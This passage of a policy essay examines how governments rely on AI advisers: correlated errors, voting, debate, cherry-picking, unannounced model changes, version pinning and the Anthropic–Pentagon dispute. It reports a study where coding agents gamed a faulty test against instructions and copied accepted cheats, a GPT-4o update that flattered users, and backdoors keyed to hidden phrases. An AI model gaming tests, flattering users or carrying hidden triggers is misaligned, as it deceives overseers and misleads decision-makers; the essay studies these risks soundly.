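The buyer can add to the problem. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification given to every coding agent. A government that sets the same acceptance tests and contract terms for all its suppliers encourages them to build similar advisers. An agency cannot change the text developers train their models on, but it can vary its own instructions. For example, it could let each supplier write its own system prompt, and it could keep some test questions hidden from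 all suppliers.

### A vote or a report of the differences

Software can easily count the votes when three models each answer yes or no, but not when each gives a list of options with reasons. The agency also has to decide how many votes are enough, and a simple majority is often the wrong rule.

Suppose the agency asks three advisers whether an attack is coming, and each misses 20 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 20 percent of quiet days. If the advisers are independent and the agency acts on a warning from any one of them, it misses 0.8 percent of attacks but has false alarms on 48.8 percent of quiet days. With the correlated advisers from the table, it misses 10.4 percent of attacks and has false alarms on 34.4 percent of quiet days. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 models, confirms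 that shared errors can change which voting threshold minimizes the harm from errors.

If two of the panel's three models come from one developer, the mistakes they share can win every vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that a large family of closely related models may provide little more information than a single vote, even though a simple count gives each model a full vote.

A vote also discards the minority's answers, even when they are right. For 98.4 percent of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. A lawyer who saw that the models disagreed could have looked up the statute. The Airbus A310 of the 1980s handled disagreement in a similar way. Two separately written programs controlled its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures took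 over.

Seeing advisers disagree affects how people decide. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from simple AI models that were right 70 percent of the time. Three advisers led to better decisions than one in two of the three tasks, and five brought no further improvement. When a person was right and a panel of three was wrong, the person kept their answer 21 to 42 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60 to 75 percent of the time if one adviser dissented, depending on the task.

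Dissent also made people less likely to correct their own mistakes. When a person was wrong and the whole panel was right, they switched to the right answer 54 to 90 percent of the time. When one adviser dissented from a correct majority, they switched only 31 to 46 percent of the time. The participants were online workers, and officials may behave differently. Still, the result supports showing a lone dissent to anyone who can investigate it, though a person who has no time to do so may do better with the majority's answer.

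Unanimous answers also need checking, and Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The officer asks each adviser to judge a claim and, separately, its opposite. An adviser that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two advisers each accept both, they share an error. In tests of models' written answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors. It missed the rest because the models' wrong answers were consistent.

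### Answering before seeing the other answers

An officer who wants a second opinion may well undermine the comparison by pasting the first model's answer into the second and asking what it thinks. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate among models removed almost all of their disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) similarly found that debate brought limited gains in accuracy and more unanimous errors.

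The order in which models speak can also affect judgments about values. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models from three developers discussed moral dilemmas. When GPT could see a verdict from earlier in the same round, its odds of giving the same verdict rose about ninefold. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemini and hardly changed for Claude. An agency that showed Claude's answer to GPT could therefore get agreement that it would not have got by showing GPT's answer to Claude.

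*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong this influence can be. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code aimed at passing that test and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

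Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, while 82 percent copied one marked as accepted. Results also varied by developer. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

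The percentages don't apply to policy advice, because these agents were writing code and the accepted cheat gave them a working method as well as an example. But the experiments show that a model that behaves well alone may behave differently once it sees what another model did and that somebody approved it, which testing each adviser separately would not reveal.

The planning cell should therefore send the same brief to each adviser in a new conversation and save every answer before any adviser sees another's. It also has to watch for indirect sharing, such as when officers file the first list in a folder that the second adviser's software searches. The advisers can criticize one another's answers afterward, as long as the officers keep the originals and nobody has marked any answer as approved.

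### Picking the model that agrees

Having more AI advisers makes it easier for an official to find one that agrees. Suppose a minister already favors boarding the ships that enforce the closure, and each adviser has a 30 percent chance of recommending it. If the advisers answer independently, the chance that at least one of three recommends it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. With eight advisers it is 94 percent. A minister who asks all eight and cites only those that agree can nearly always claim support from an AI model.

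This need not be dishonest. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites a review that describes confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what we already believe, as largely unintentional. The study also notes that people become more confident when advice agrees with them. Officials may not have to compare models to find one that agrees with them, since most of the systems that answered Timoneda's questions about abortion moved toward the user's own politics.

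*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants which of several AI advisers they would consult about a dilemma. They chose one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision in 40 percent of cases, one that shared both their reasons and their decision in 31 percent, and one that shared only their decision in 29 percent. This somewhat eases the concern that officials will choose advisers merely to get approval. But in 71 percent of cases people chose an adviser that reasoned from values they held, and such an adviser is unlikely to question those values.

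An agency can make it harder to use models' answers selectively by deciding which models to consult before anyone asks a question, and by putting every answer in the file. It also helps if someone other than the decision-maker asks the questions. A minister can still choose the advice they agree with, but colleagues can see what the other models recommended.

### Where no answer is correct

The case for voting assumes that there is a right answer. If each voter is right more often than not and errs independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and almost certain to be right in a very large one. But there is no such answer to the question of whether to accept a higher risk of war to keep a strait open, even if everyone agrees on the facts. A model's reply reflects how its developer trained it to weigh the risk.

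On such a question, the same mathematics means that a vote reflects the most common leaning among the suppliers the agency chose. Suppose 60 percent of the developers in a large market train their models to be slow to propose force. A panel of three models picked at random will have a cautious majority 65 percent of the time, and a panel of nine 73 percent of the time. As the panel grows, a cautious verdict becomes almost certain, though nobody has shown that caution is right. If the agency instead buys only from developers whose models readily propose force, the vote will favor force just as reliably.

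Whoever chooses the suppliers therefore strongly influences the result. A vote can also hide leanings that the models share, such as the mild leftward lean that several showed on abstract political questions. Adding another developer whose model leans the same way makes the majority larger and the official more confident.

Comparing the answers is still useful, because if the models agree on the facts but reach different answers, the difference probably comes from how they weigh those facts. The planning cell can check this by splitting its question in two. It can first ask each model how likely boarding is to lead to shooting, and compare the estimates with one another and with past crises. It can then ask what level of risk each model treated as too high, and give the minister those answers side by side without tallying them as votes.

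## How a model's advice can change without its user's decision

An agency that learns its AI adviser's leanings in March is assuming they will be the same in July. The model's supplier can make changes that alter them at any time, often without announcing it. It can replace the weights, edit the standing instructions, adjust the filters, or change the software and settings that run the model. It can also retire the model, leaving the agency to find a replacement. Suppliers' own accounts of such changes, nearly all from consumer and commercial products, show that they sometimes took weeks to notice the damage these changes had caused.

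### An alias that moves to a new version

The developer usually decides when an alias switches to a new version, and the user still sees the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users saw the name "GPT-4o" throughout.

OpenAI began releasing one of those updates on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It did not announce the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

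The cause was a set of changes to training. OpenAI trains its models to raise several scores, and it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. It had also made several other changes that each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learned to give such answers.

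The new version did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and people in a small trial liked it, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial and released it, a decision it later called wrong. This should worry a government, because a model that encourages impulsive action would do the most harm to a minister who already wanted to board the ships in the strait, and that minister would probably have given its answer a thumbs-up.

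Customers whose own software calls a model can face the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to a different version. Between the tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. A business using that name would have had no reason to look for a change, because its own code had not changed.

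Within months of GPT-4's release, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, about the level of random guessing, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, though it improved on questions that require several pieces of knowledge. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers put questions to the same version again, its answers differed only 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in the other.

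Critics objected that part of the measured decline reflected the format of the answers rather than the model's ability. If a model writes a correct program but puts formatting marks around it, a test that runs the whole reply as code will count a failure. Chen and colleagues did find more formatting mistakes in the June versions' code, and they thought a weaker ability to follow instructions was behind many of the changes. The objection is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 had simply become less intelligent. It matters less to a customer whose software stopped working, and it does not explain why GPT-4 answered fewer opinion questions.

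### A changed system prompt

A company can edit its part of the system prompt in minutes, usually without telling users. The best-documented cases involve the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Elon Musk's social network.

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such change. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI called the change unauthorized and said it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company reversed the change and promised extra checks, and according to the AI Incident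 Database, it also pledged to publish Grok's system prompts.

Users noticed at once because the subject was out of place. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, a diplomat preparing for a visit there might have mistaken the answer for ordinary background information.

The second failure came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed the posts on a change to related code, made at about 11 p.m. on July 7, that brought back discarded instructions. These told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

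Staff at xAI saw the problem on the morning of July 8 and disabled the bot after the change had been live for 16 hours. They tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, removed the old code and published the new prompt. The Pentagon announced xAI's award on July 14. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, thought the timing was likely to raise eyebrows. On July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers, so the company seems to have wanted a similar tone, even if it didn't want the same result.

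Other changes to Grok were plainly deliberate. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's. Fortune (2025) reported that some users complained of a tilt to the right after Grok received new instructions to assume that some media information was biased. In one reply, Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

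The New York Times tested how such edits changed Grok's answers by running it with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so a prompt is a fast and inexpensive but imprecise way to steer a model.

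The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these instructions. According to The Decoder, it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. An agency that bought that version would have avoided most of the slant in the public one, but it would still have needed to know what its own contractor had written in the prompt.

Some edits change a model's advice even though nobody has a political aim. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted Claude Code, its programming tool, to be less wordy, so it told the model to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the release, scores fell by 3 percent on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. In a planning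 cell, the same instruction could easily lead the model to give the officers four options instead of five, or to omit the sentence that explains why the fourth is dangerous.

### A filter that blocks or reroutes

The developer or host of a model normally sets its filters. A stricter filter can block an answer that the same model gave a week earlier, though the user will at least notice that the answer is missing. OpenAI runs programs that check GPT-5.6's output for signs of cyber or biological misuse as the model writes. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold it if the review finds a violation.

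Rerouting is harder to notice. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early 2026 with filters that send suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the filters sometimes flag legitimate work and that users can regain access to the newer model by joining a program that verifies their identity. OpenAI expected the filters to affect very little traffic. It published the policy, but at the time only a test version of one of its applications told users when their requests had been rerouted.

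In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News reported that the model became much slower and felt very different one afternoon in February. The user turned on detailed logging and found the name of a GPT-5.2 version in the records. This is one person's unverified report, but it fits the policy. Few officers would think to read a log, and many would not have access to one. A military analyst who asked how a neighboring state might attack a port's computers would be using the kind of language such a filter looks for.

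### Serving software and settings

A model's weights need serving software to run them on chips. The developer or cloud provider decides when to change that software, and often does, mainly to save money. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations at every major layer of the company's systems, including the software that runs its models. Engineers can also compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and can slightly change its answers. Customers seldom hear about such work because the engineers don't expect it to affect them.

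Some Claude users got worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults. The first began on August 5, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer documents. This initially affected 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load increased the share, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of requests were misrouted. A user whose first question reached a wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation, so a few people got consistently worse answers while their colleagues noticed nothing.

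The other two faults affected how Claude picks its words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word or fragment, then draws one at random from the likely ones. From August 25, a bad setting occasionally gave a high probability to fragments that made no sense, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. New code released at about the same time exposed a bug that made a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes return the wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

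Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Engineers would have even less information about a decline on the Pentagon's systems, where Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses Claude.

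Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, and by September 16 the correction had reached its own services and Google's cloud. It reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12. Anthropic marked the incident resolved on September 17 in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), although according to the postmortem linked there, the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. The weights never changed, so pinning Sonnet 4 did not protect customers.

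Settings can have a similar effect. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers, because long waits made the program seem frozen. Anthropic notified users on screen, and most kept the new default, but it reversed the change on April 7 after users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. On March 26, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause because the bug had passed human and automated reviews.

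OpenAI made a quieter change in July 2026. *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that OpenAI cut the amount of text GPT-5.6 could take in at once within Codex, its programming tool, from 372,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 272,000. Developers spotted the change in the tool's public code, and OpenAI had published no reason for it. With less room, Codex has to summarize the earlier part of a long session sooner, and each summary may omit something important. If planners spent a day working through the strait crisis in such a tool, their morning instruction to rule out strikes on the mainland could be missing from the summary by the afternoon.

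### A retirement that forces a move

Retirement is the easiest change to anticipate because the developer normally announces a date. According to its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), OpenAI told people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account on July 31, 2026, that GPT-5.4 would be removed on August 31. It named a replacement and advised them to update their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks before then. Customers who used the model through their own software could keep it, so one version can have different retirement dates in different products.

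A month's notice gives a customer time to change the model's name in its software. Finding out how the replacement's answers differ takes longer, and the notice did not describe the differences. If a contractor receives the notice and chooses the new model for an office, the office may learn of the change late or not at all. A customer's own leadership can also order a change, as when civilian agencies lost access to Claude on USAi the day President Trump told them to stop using it.

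### The same brief, two weeks apart

On the third of the month, the crisis-planning cell gives developer A's model its brief on the closed strait. The model lists its usual five options, with naval escorts last. It warns that one misread radar contact during an escort could start a battle, and it recommends escorts only if mediation fails.

On the seventeenth the strait is still closed and nothing else has happened. An officer needs a new paper for the minister and sends the same brief, word for word. The name at the top of the screen hasn't changed, and the model returns the same five options under the same headings, in the same measured tone. But escorts are now third, the warning is now only "some risk of incidents", and the model recommends starting escorts alongside mediation.

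The officer who compares the two papers, if anyone does, can reasonably suppose that models vary from one run to the next, or that a closure that has lasted longer may justify a firmer response. Neither explanation would lead anyone to call the supplier. Yet developer A may have moved the alias to a new version, or the contractor may have added a line asking for shorter answers, which cut most of the warning. A filter may also have reacted to the mention of radar and sent the brief to an older model. The officers would see the same thing in each case. If the new list had instead delayed escorts until every other measure had failed, the paper would have looked prudent.

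The effect is easier to see across a whole government. Suppose 200 offices use the same alias, and an update raises the chance that the model recommends escorts from 30 to 40 percent. On average, 80 offices will get that recommendation instead of 60. No office has reason to find its answer odd, because the old version gave the same answer 30 percent of the time. A minister who reads the 20 additional papers recommending escorts may think that staff increasingly favor them.

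### Steering, side effects and faults

A company's owner or staff may deliberately change a model's opinions. Training or a new instruction may also alter its answers in a way nobody intended, and sometimes the software is broken. Users can't easily tell these causes apart, but the cause affects how hard the company will try to undo the change.

| Change | Cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
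| Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate steering, which xAI says it did not authorize | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Fault, by xAI's account: an update brought back old instructions | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Side effect of training | About 5 days |
| Claude, misrouted requests, 2025 | Fault | 30 days until the first fix |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | Deliberate choice in favor of speed | 34 days |
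| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | Fault | 15 days |
| Claude Code, shorter answers, 2026 | Side effect of an instruction | 4 days |

The two most glaring failures lasted less than a day, while most of the subtler ones lasted for weeks. (Anthropic caught the shorter answers quickly because it was already investigating complaints.) This list probably understates the problem, since it can include only changes that somebody noticed. OpenAI learned about the problem with GPT-4o within two days from a huge number of users. A planning cell has eight officers, and they would see nothing to complain about if a model became slightly readier to propose escorts.

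Of the seven changes, only the GPT-4o update replaced the model's weights. If customers had been able to pin the earlier version, they would have avoided that change but not the other six.

Deliberate steering worries a government most, because the company has no wish to reverse it. When Musk promised a fix by morning, he meant to change the answer Grok had been giving, so a customer who complained about the new answer would have been asking xAI to restore what its owner considered an error. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, disliked the results of their mistakes as much as their customers did, and published long explanations. Outsiders can inspect steering done through a prompt if the company publishes the prompt, as xAI promised to do after May, but steering done through training leaves no such text to inspect.

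### Consumer products and government systems

The GPT-4o and Grok failures happened in consumer products. The Claude faults of 2025 also affected businesses that call the model from their own software, and the Codex and Claude Code changes affected programmers, many of them at work. None of these is a documented change inside a government system.

Federal agencies can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where the misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults did not affect outside clouds. Anthropic gives no separate figures for government customers. Mathews reported that xAI planned to build custom models for national security customers, so the version of Grok that officers use may not have the prompt that misfired on X.

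The Pentagon checks each new Claude model, so it is better protected than most customers against an unexpected version. Those checks do not automatically cover a contractor's instructions, a filter's settings or the serving software. A classified system also has fewer users to notice a change, and officials who did notice one might not be free to make it public. Civilian offices that use an ordinary commercial product, as the CDC did with Claude, are exposed to the same changes as any other customer.

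## Fixing the model version in government clouds

An agency that wants a model's advice in July to be comparable with its advice in March has to fix the model version, keep the instructions and settings around it the same, and check whether anyone has changed them. It also has to prepare for the supplier to withdraw the version. Most of this work is clerical, but the cloud provider's schedule limits how long the agency can keep the same setup.

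### Pinning step by step

The crisis-planning cell's software calls developer A's model by an alias. To pin the model properly, the officers and their contractor would have to do six things:

1. Choose a version by its exact name, and check its retirement date before anyone spends time testing it.
2. Turn off automatic upgrades, both in the cell's own software and in the cloud account, which the contractor may control.
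3. Record the system prompt, the filter settings, the amount of reasoning, the limit on answer length and the temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters into the choice of words.
4. Test that whole configuration on past crises and keep the answers.
5. Have a named official approve the configuration or reject it.
6. Log, beside every answer, the version and configuration that produced it.

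Recording the system prompt is the step most likely to fail, because the contractor wrote part of it and may consider the text a trade secret. If the contractor won't share the text, it can still give the cell a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone edits even one word. The officers could then tell that the prompt had changed, but not what the change was.

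The log should record the version name that the service returns with each answer, since it may differ from the one the software requested. The Hacker News user who suspected that OpenAI was rerouting requests found the older model's name in such a record. The officer with two papers on the strait, written two weeks apart, could quickly check the log to see whether the version or the recorded settings had changed. If neither had changed, the officer could ask the same question several more times to see whether chance explained the difference between the papers.

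A cell of eight officers will struggle to do all this for every model it uses. A central office could pin and test one configuration for 200 offices, which is cheaper and probably more thorough. But all 200 would then have the same omissions, so the central office should offer pinned versions from at least two developers.

### The terms of three large clouds

Agencies usually rent models from a cloud provider. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock serve government customers from separate regions, called Azure Government and GovCloud, while Google mostly adds controls to its ordinary cloud service, Vertex AI. The three companies' general terms in 2025 differed most in what happened if the customer did nothing.

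| General terms in 2025 | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version name | Model name plus a separate version, usually a date | One long identifier, with a date for Claude models | A numbered name for some models, a plain name for others |
| If the customer does nothing | Moves to the new default version | Stays on the version until it ends | Stays if the software uses an exact name, moves if it uses an alias |
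| Minimum life of a finished version | 12 months | 12 months | About 12 months, by the listed dates |
| Notice of retirement | At least 60 days | At least 6 months | Retirement date listed with the version |

Microsoft let customers change the default in two ways. They could stay on a version until it expired and then move automatically to its successor, or they could refuse automatic upgrades, in which case their software stopped getting answers on the retirement date. Waiting until expiry is probably a sensible compromise for a program that sorts mail, but for an adviser it means that an untested model takes over on a fixed date, possibly in the middle of a crisis. The planning cell should refuse automatic upgrades and keep developer B's model ready in case it hasn't moved to a new version by the retirement date.

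An agency can't tell from a model's name alone whether it identifies a fixed version or is an alias, so it has to check the provider's list. In Google's Gemini 2.0 family, a name ending in 001 identified one version, and the same name without that suffix was an alias. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the name without a suffix identified the finished version.

The length of the notice period matters because the cell needs time to test and approve a replacement. If that takes eight weeks, 60 days' notice leaves it four days to spare, while six months' notice leaves about four months.

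How long an agency can use a version also depends on when the provider starts counting its minimum life. Government regions usually offer fewer versions than commercial ones and get them later. Suppose a version reaches the government region six months after its commercial release, and testing takes two more. If a twelve-month minimum life runs from the commercial release, the agency may have only four months of approved use, and it will spend the last two of them testing the successor. An agency should get the retirement date for its own region in writing.

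### One model's dates

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024. In October 2024 it released a noticeably different model under the same product name, and only the date in the full identifier distinguished the two. An official who wrote "we use Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in a file that winter would not have recorded which of the two models gave the advice.

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) records that in June 2025 the government authorized Claude for unclassified work at the highest levels of cloud security certification. On Amazon's government cloud, that authorization covered the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

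| Event | Date | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | June 20, 2024 | 0 |
| Authorization for sensitive unclassified work | June 2025 | About 12 months |
| Anthropic's notice of retirement | August 13, 2025 | Almost 14 months |
| Retirement from Anthropic's own service | October 28, 2025 | 16 months |

The version was about a year old by the time agencies could use it for this work, and Anthropic had already released two newer generations of Sonnet. Notice of its retirement came roughly two months later. Under Anthropic's retirement schedule, an agency that had waited for the authorization would have had the model for less than five months. Customers on Amazon's cloud followed Amazon's schedule, which gave six months' notice and kept the model available into 2026.

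So a government that fixes its model version may get that version late and lose access to it soon afterward. One benefit of the delay before authorization is that other customers have already spent a year finding the version's faults.

### Remote service and isolated networks

When an agency calls a model over the internet, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. The provider can change the serving software and the filters, redirect an alias, or cut off the account. Pinning a version therefore relies on the provider's promise to keep serving the same weights. The agency can check this only by watching the model names in its log and repeating old questions.

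For an isolated classified network, the developer delivers a copy of the weights to the department or its contractor, and the copy runs on machines the developer can't reach. Each new version has to be delivered separately, and somebody has to install it.

| | Remotely served model | Model on an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the weights | Developer or cloud provider | Department or its contractor |
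| Who can change filters and serving software | Developer or cloud provider | Whoever runs the isolated system |
| Whether the developer can see prompts | Depends on the service and contract | Not without a connection or someone inside |
| Effect of a public retirement date | The version stops answering | The copy still works, but the right to use it may end |
| Speed of a correction | Possibly hours | A new delivery, review and installation |

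Isolating the network makes a version pin much stronger, but it also makes faults slower to fix. Anthropic corrected a routing fault in its public service within weeks. On an isolated network, its engineers would first have to learn of a fault from people who may not be free to describe what they were doing. The contractor supplying the model can also still edit the system prompt from inside the network, so isolation protects against the developer more than against the supplier.

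### The Michael memo

Emil Michael set out the Pentagon's main technical case against depending on Anthropic in a memo he wrote on March 2, 2026. He warned that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also said the department would be operating a black box that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

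Pinning addresses these separate claims to very different degrees. The Northern District of California found the fear of a change during an operation unsupported, because nothing in the government's record described, even at a high level, how Anthropic could make one. Anthropic's unrebutted evidence was that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that its part in deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor.

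Bot Mutiny reports that Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and that he wrote of "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. A commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions might well have the same doubts. But Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop that use, and no one disputed that Dario Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

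Drift, as the memo describes it, requires new data to reach the model, which could happen only if Anthropic trained a new model and the department installed it. A fixed model can still become outdated as the world changes, and keeping the same version longer makes that worse.

Michael's best point is about hidden bias. Fixing the model version preserves any bias it already has, and nobody can find one by inspecting the weights. Lin accepted that language models can reflect skewed or mistaken judgments in their training data, but she objected that the government never explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to catch such a bias.

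The cloud providers and the department tested each new Claude model extensively, giving it prompts resembling real tasks and comparing its behavior with set baselines and with human responses. Anthropic did not perform or supervise this testing and could only respond to the department's feedback.

Testing still can't prove that a bias is absent. If a model slants its answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test of 30 prompts drawn from the same kind of work has about a 3 percent chance of including such a prompt. The department would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance, and someone would have to recognize the slant. A deliberate backdoor would be harder to find, since its maker could make it respond only to a phrase that no tester would think to type. Lin was right that the government had made no case for treating Anthropic as the special risk, but the department has good reason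 to worry about what any developer's model might contain.

By the July hearing, the government's argument had moved from changes in a running model to new guardrails in the next one. Parloff reported that Lin asked how this differed from buying drones, since each shipment might contain a component that makes the drone self-destruct. The government's lawyer answered that AI models are harder to inspect than hardware.

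Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that the same is true of every frontier developer. He also said that a saboteur would have promised the department anything and then quietly done the damage, whereas Anthropic had refused in public. This is a good argument about Anthropic's motives, but it does little to help a customer judge a company that agrees to every clause.

### What the D.C. Circuit made of it

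The appeals court that upheld the exclusion of Claude in September did not rely on Anthropic having a remote switch. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic said it had no back door, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude by training each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared" a change to Claude's design that would stop it from doing national security work.

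The judges had signaled this in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* adds that the panel pressed both sides on whether that opacity justified the designation and whether the department had a less intrusive way to leave.

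According to CCIA, Judge Karen Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statute's meaning, so it did not address the point about amber. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she told Anthropic's lawyer in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, despite Michael's memo. The majority and the dissent can therefore both accept that a deployed Claude model stays as it is. They disagree about whether openly building limits into the next model makes a company a supply chain risk.

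AFPI, a policy institute that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is true, and it is the best reason for having both hedges. But the argument applies to every developer, so it doesn't justify excluding only one.

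The majority is right that the department can't use the same version for years, but the department can decide when to replace it and can reject a replacement that fails its tests. An agency that pins its version has to look for new restrictions only when it considers a new model. If it also has a second developer's model ready, it can reject a bad replacement without having to keep using the old version.

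The amber argument also bears on retirement. The 2018 law that the D.C. Circuit applied covers manipulation of a product's "retirement", a word that does not appear in the statute in Lin's case. Under the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", a developer that withdraws a version the Pentagon still needs might arguably fall within the definition. The panel did not decide that question, and such a reading would be odd because every developer retires versions. A contract with a fixed retirement date would serve both sides better than relying on the statute.

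### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon leaves OpenAI with more continuing control than Anthropic had. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, rather than on devices in the field, and would run its own safeguards around them. It presented this as better protection than contract language alone, because OpenAI could check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits.

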